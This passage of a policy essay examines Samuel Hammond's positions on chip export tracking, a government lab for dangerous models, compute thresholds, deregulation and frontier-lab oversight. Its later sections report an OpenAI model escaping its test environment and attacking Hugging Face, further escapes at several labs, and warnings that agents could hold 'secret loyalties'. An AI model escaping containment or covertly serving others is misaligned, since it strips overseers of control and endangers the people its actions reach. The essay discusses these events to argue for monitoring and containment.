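Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof. The best evidence that they can work is a system that a small team of software engineers built in a few weeks from readily available software and demonstrated on an H100. The Foundation adds that Nvidia has acknowledged its chips can already send the necessary data, so a firmware update might be enough, even for chips already abroad. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, who leads the bill with Huizenga, that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review.

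But a working prototype doesn't show how often the checks would fail in daily use. Suppose exporters track a million chips and 1% of them miss their checks in a month because of repairs or network faults. That would produce 10,000 alerts, or 1,000 for each of the ten new employees the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need, and smuggling could go unnoticed among the false alarms. The June text would give companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they had to report it. This should remove most of the harmless cases, but it would also give smugglers more time before a report.

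The Foundation answers that tracking only has to make smuggling harder. A lab that wants to train a large model needs thousands of chips, and it would have to fake the location of every one or let them all stop reporting. BIS could ignore three missing chips and investigate a site that lost 3,000. This is the most convincing part of the case for tracking, because large clusters are also what Hammond most wants to keep from China. Tracking works less well against a smuggler who buys a few dozen chips from each of a hundred small firms.

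### Would foreign buyers accept it, and would they get more chips?

Foreign customers may not want hardware that sends data to Washington, even if it sends very little. If enough of them bought from Huawei instead, the Act would harm the industry it is meant to protect. Tiahrt (2026) made a broader version of this argument in November in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, which urged Congress to pass the defense bill without measures that would hurt American chipmakers.

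Supporters can answer that buyers have few alternatives for now because Huawei makes so few chips. The June text also requires a yearly assessment of foreign competition, and Commerce could use the waiver if customers start to leave. Chinese buyers are a harder case. The requirement covers exports to any foreign country, so it appears to include the H200s that Washington licenses for China. Commerce could let those buyers choose audits instead, but Beijing is unlikely to prefer American inspectors.

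Supporters also say that tracking would let buyers get more chips with less trouble, but the June text offers little assurance of that. Commerce would have to include in its first report any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to make any, or act on them. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested faster licensing for chips with better mechanisms, while the June text mentions only unspecified "incentives". The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to lead BIS to refuse more licences.

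Southeast Asia would be a good place to try the bargain, because the November rule on remote access also requires licences for advanced chips bound for several countries there. If a Malaysian data center can prove every month that it still has its chips, Commerce has less reason to delay its next order. But the rule also limits chip rentals by Chinese companies, so the data center would still have to show who its customers are.

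## What does he want from American AI labs, and how does that fit his case for deregulation?

Chip controls don't limit what American AI companies may train. Hammond's first plan for those companies, from May 2023, was his most demanding. Since then he has mostly asked for tests, disclosure and monitoring at the frontier, and for looser rules almost everywhere else.

### A government laboratory for dangerous models

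Hammond called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety in an essay for Politico and gave more detail a week later in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a post for FAI. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture overseen by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on keeping AI under control. Hammond wanted to stop the arms race between the companies and find out what powerful models could do years before anyone could profitably build them.

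A company's duties would depend on the risk of its work:

| Tier | Work covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Products and research based on existing models | None |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best | Disclose plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, keep the weights private |
| Red | The largest training runs and the riskiest experiments | Work only in secure government data centers |

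The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

Hammond noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, while GPT-4 cost at most $200 million to train. He thought several billion dollars would let the government train models well beyond what companies could justify commercially. Some researchers would train models to behave badly and study how they fail. Other government sites would let academics examine the inner workings of large models.

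The red-tier work would take place behind an air gap, on computers with no connection to outside networks. Hammond wanted the gap to stop a model from escaping onto the internet. It would also hinder hackers, but an employee could still carry out a copy of the weights. He doesn't discuss theft in the post. He came closer to the subject at a September 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), where he said that foreign nationals, including Chinese nationals, were developing some of the most sensitive technologies, and that "we have to compartmentalize in some cases". Theft matters a good deal for his chip policy, because a thief gets the product of a huge training run and needs only enough chips to run the model. In June 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked the administration to consider how to protect weights from China, according to Insurance Journal's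 *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

The project might have created the danger it was meant to study. Hammond accepted that it could jump straight to superintelligence, and said he would rather test that possibility under controlled conditions. But nobody could be sure the controls would hold against a system more capable than any yet built. He also criticised the European Union for considering a ban on unlicensed language models, although his own red tier would have banned companies from doing their largest training runs in their own data centers. His ban would have affected only a few very large companies, while he expected the European one to stifle open-source research.

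### Where to draw the line

By December 2023 Hammond was defending a much milder policy. In *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) told a House subcommittee that he was "particularly impressed" by how President Biden's October executive order on AI treated the most powerful models. The order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data.

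A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is six operations for each parameter and each piece of text. A model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 12 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about a fifth of the general limit:

- 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^25

Hammond told the subcommittee that the general line was roughly a hundred times above GPT-4. That looks far too high. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which makes the line five times higher. The error matters because it overstates how long models would take to reach the line. If the compute used by the largest models grows fourfold a year, they would pass a fivefold gap in 14 months and a hundredfold gap in 40. Hammond's forecast that no company would cross the line for "a year or more" fits the smaller gap better.

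The order's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Hammond conceded that this might be controversial but thought the security risk justified it. In the 2024 Theses he added that the information would be worth having even if AGI was far away, because the government couldn't know that in advance. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied to each thesis in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* (2024) and agreed with 71 of them, including all eight on overseeing the labs. But he would have preferred a new law, and defended the use of the Act mainly because Congress seemed unable to pass one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

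No federal law now sets a compute threshold for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, low enough to cover a model of GPT-4's size.

These thresholds become outdated in two opposite ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a run above the threshold. At Hammond's upper figure for GPT-4, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost up to $1 billion in 2023. A tenfold fall in the price of computing would cut that to $100 million. And as training methods improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26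 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026.

Hammond recognised the second problem. He wrote in his Manhattan Project post that the threshold might have to be lowered after a breakthrough, and he noted in his testimony that the Commerce Department could update it. But a lower threshold would cover more companies, and he likes thresholds because they cover so few. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a run of 4 × 10^24 operations costs at most $40 million, well under the $100 million he used in the Theses to describe the runs that should face testing and disclosure.

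A model can also improve after its initial training. In his 2025 testimony Hammond credited most recent progress to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. SB 53 counts the operations used in this later training but not the compute used to run the finished model, even though a team of agents working on a problem for a week can do things that the same model can't do in a single answer. Mowshowitz defends compute thresholds on the grounds that their mistakes are false alarms, where a company spends a lot and gets a poor model, but a threshold can also miss a capable model built by an efficient developer.

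A compute threshold is a good way to decide which companies to examine, as long as someone keeps revising it, but it is a poor test of whether a model is safe.

### Why he also wants deregulation

Hammond bases his case for both oversight and deregulation on the speed of AI progress. He thinks the government should closely watch the few companies at the frontier, because they will produce the largest surprises. He expects that everyone else will have to adapt quickly, and that detailed rules written for an older economy will slow them down. The Theses therefore recommend "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors".

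In his 2023 testimony, Hammond gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new drug molecules in a typical year. He thought the agency could not cope without deep reform if AI raised the number of good candidates to 500 or 5,000. He also argues that legislators write laws assuming that officials will catch only some offenders. A city that catches one speeding driver in a thousand can set a low limit and a high fine. If AI lets the city catch all of them, the same law becomes far harsher.

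He also prefers rules about the technology to rules about its uses. Rules about uses have to cover every bank, school and hospital that adopts AI, while a rule on very large training runs applies to only a few developers. The cost to those developers would be small, because a million dollars of testing adds 1% to the cost of a $100 million run. Mowshowitz agrees, and says a company's real worry is that it might fail the test.

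But small models can do harm too. At the 2025 hearing, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution described algorithms that deny people home loans by wrongly rating them as bad credit risks. A credit-scoring model needs a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Turner Lee wanted independent audits of automated decisions, and cited the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as existing protections. Hammond says older laws are the main regulatory barrier to commercial use of AI. Overseeing the frontier labs is no substitute for laws like the two Turner Lee cited, so it matters which older laws he would loosen, and the Theses don't name them.

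His advice to the states has also become harder to reconcile with his defense of thresholds. The Theses urge states to avoid an incompatible patchwork of AI safety rules, but since Trump revoked Biden's order, the only American laws with the kind of threshold he defended have been state laws. Mowshowitz anticipated this problem in 2024, when he thought states should mostly stay out of AI regulation but that a California law was a reasonable second best while Congress did nothing.

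Hammond wants few restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download. He wrote in 2024 that no major open model had been dangerous so far, that such models help people build defenses, and that it is pointless to restrict capabilities that are cheap to train from scratch. He expected the most dangerous models to be expensive, "at least initially", so that only large companies could build them. He did not think companies should release everything, and predicted that within two years frontier models would have capabilities that even many open-source advocates would consider too dangerous to publish. Mowshowitz gave that about a 25% chance, because he expected the advocates to keep supporting publication until there was a catastrophe.

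The weak point is that "initially" may not last long. Hammond told the 2025 hearing that the cost of matching a given model falls by orders of magnitude in later generations, and that powerful capabilities might then spread faster than institutions could adapt. Monitoring frontier AI development would give the government some warning of this but wouldn't prevent it. American disclosure rules also don't apply to the Chinese lab Moonshot, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. For labs like Moonshot, Hammond relies mainly on chip controls.

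Hammond calls "accelerate or decelerate" a false choice. He compares technology to a search down branching paths, and thinks the choice of path usually matters more than the speed. A person can want faster progress in housing and medicine and still worry about superintelligence. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They would avoid overregulation for now while building the government's ability to act. Mowshowitz partly disagrees, arguing that progress on key parts of AI tends to speed up whatever comes next.

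The Theses allow one exception, for cases where speed leaves too little time to change course, and that exception has become more important since 2024. In the 2025 hearing, Hammond said he expected AI systems to begin building their own successors this decade. If a lab can produce a new generation in weeks, a government that needs months to study a disclosure will always be studying a model the lab has already replaced. His argument is convincing for most of the economy, but much less so for the few labs he wants to oversee.

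### What happened when the government stepped in

Hammond did worry that narrow oversight might grow. Biden's order also required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Hammond called this an embryonic "KYC for compute", after banks' know-your-customer checks, and asked Congress to guard against "mission creep".

The government intervened much more heavily in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own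 foreign employees. Hammond had spoken of separating staff from secrets "in some cases", but this order covered all of the company's foreign staff. By midnight, Anthropic had turned both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) concluded that the United States was still running "essentially a licensing regime" for frontier models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had wanted to stop Americans from using Fable as well, and knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down.

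Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether offering access to a model counts as an export, since BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release of technology. Hammond's colleague Dean Ball, a senior fellow at FAI and former Trump adviser, criticized the order in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), saying the government had shown it would "arbitrarily and abruptly" take the best American models away from foreign users.

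The episode is only partly an example of narrow oversight expanding. Biden's reporting rule had been out of force for 17 months, so the order can't have grown out of it. The order's legal authority came from export-control law, which Hammond wants the government to use more forcefully against chip sales. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have extended that law to closed models, as Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* described in 2025.

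The Atlantic Council complains that the criteria were secret and wants Congress to write binding rules. The published threshold with known tests that Hammond favored in 2023 would be more predictable than a letter to one company. But the Theses also advise against comprehensive laws during a technological upheaval and say that governments need wide discretion when events move fast, though the Fable order shows how harmful that discretion can be.

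The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Hammond gives a similar reason for focusing on hardware. The objection holds for open or stolen weights, which nobody can recall. But Fable ran on computers that Anthropic could control, and the company switched it off within hours.

### Does he ask enough of the labs?

Mowshowitz's main addition to the Theses' section on oversight is that the government also needs "the ability to intervene". Under Hammond's proposals from 2023 and 2024, officials would learn that a model had failed a safety test, but the proposals don't cover what should happen next. In his 2025 testimony, Hammond called real-time monitoring of frontier capabilities a national security imperative, mainly because it would give the government time to prepare and adapt.

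The labs' conduct in 2026 made this gap look worse. In his essay *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (12 August 2026), Hammond recounted that an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that its agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone noticed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had all reported several escapes, which he treated as representative of how well companies can control their models. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (2026), he said that labs must monitor powerful models during testing and called OpenAI's failure "unbelievably negligent".

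His 2023 plan addressed this danger by keeping the riskiest models behind an air gap. The milder policy he defended later would have required OpenAI to report its test results, which would help little if the accident happened during testing. A compute threshold has the advantage of depending on training, so it can impose duties on a company before it releases anything. But those duties would have to include monitoring and containment as well as disclosure.

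Others have asked for more specific laws. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and transparency about how labs manage the risks of automating their own research. It also wants Congress to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would give the center $100 million a year and set transparency rules similar to California's and New York's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Those rules are close to the disclosure Hammond defended in 2024, but the 269-page draft is also the kind of broad statute he warned against.

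Hammond doesn't fit neatly into either coalition that might pass such a law. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one as an alliance of progressives and populists who want to constrain big technology companies, and the other as pragmatists who want faster adoption. He shares the first group's suspicion of the frontier labs and the second's wish to see AI adopted.

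In his November 2026 statement, Hammond calls for "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations" for super-intelligence, but names no specific duties for the labs. He warns that untested agents on government systems might have "secret loyalties" and covertly serve someone else. He also wants officials to stop treating frontier systems like ordinary software. The White House had adopted similar language a month earlier, when it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

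The statement keeps his distinction between the frontier and everything else but changes the test. In 2023 and 2024 he identified the most advanced developers by the size of their training runs. His new definition of super-intelligence depends on what a system can do, which avoids the problem of efficient models falling below a compute threshold. It is harder to apply in advance, because a regulator can estimate the number of operations before training begins but can't test whether a system beats human experts until it is working.
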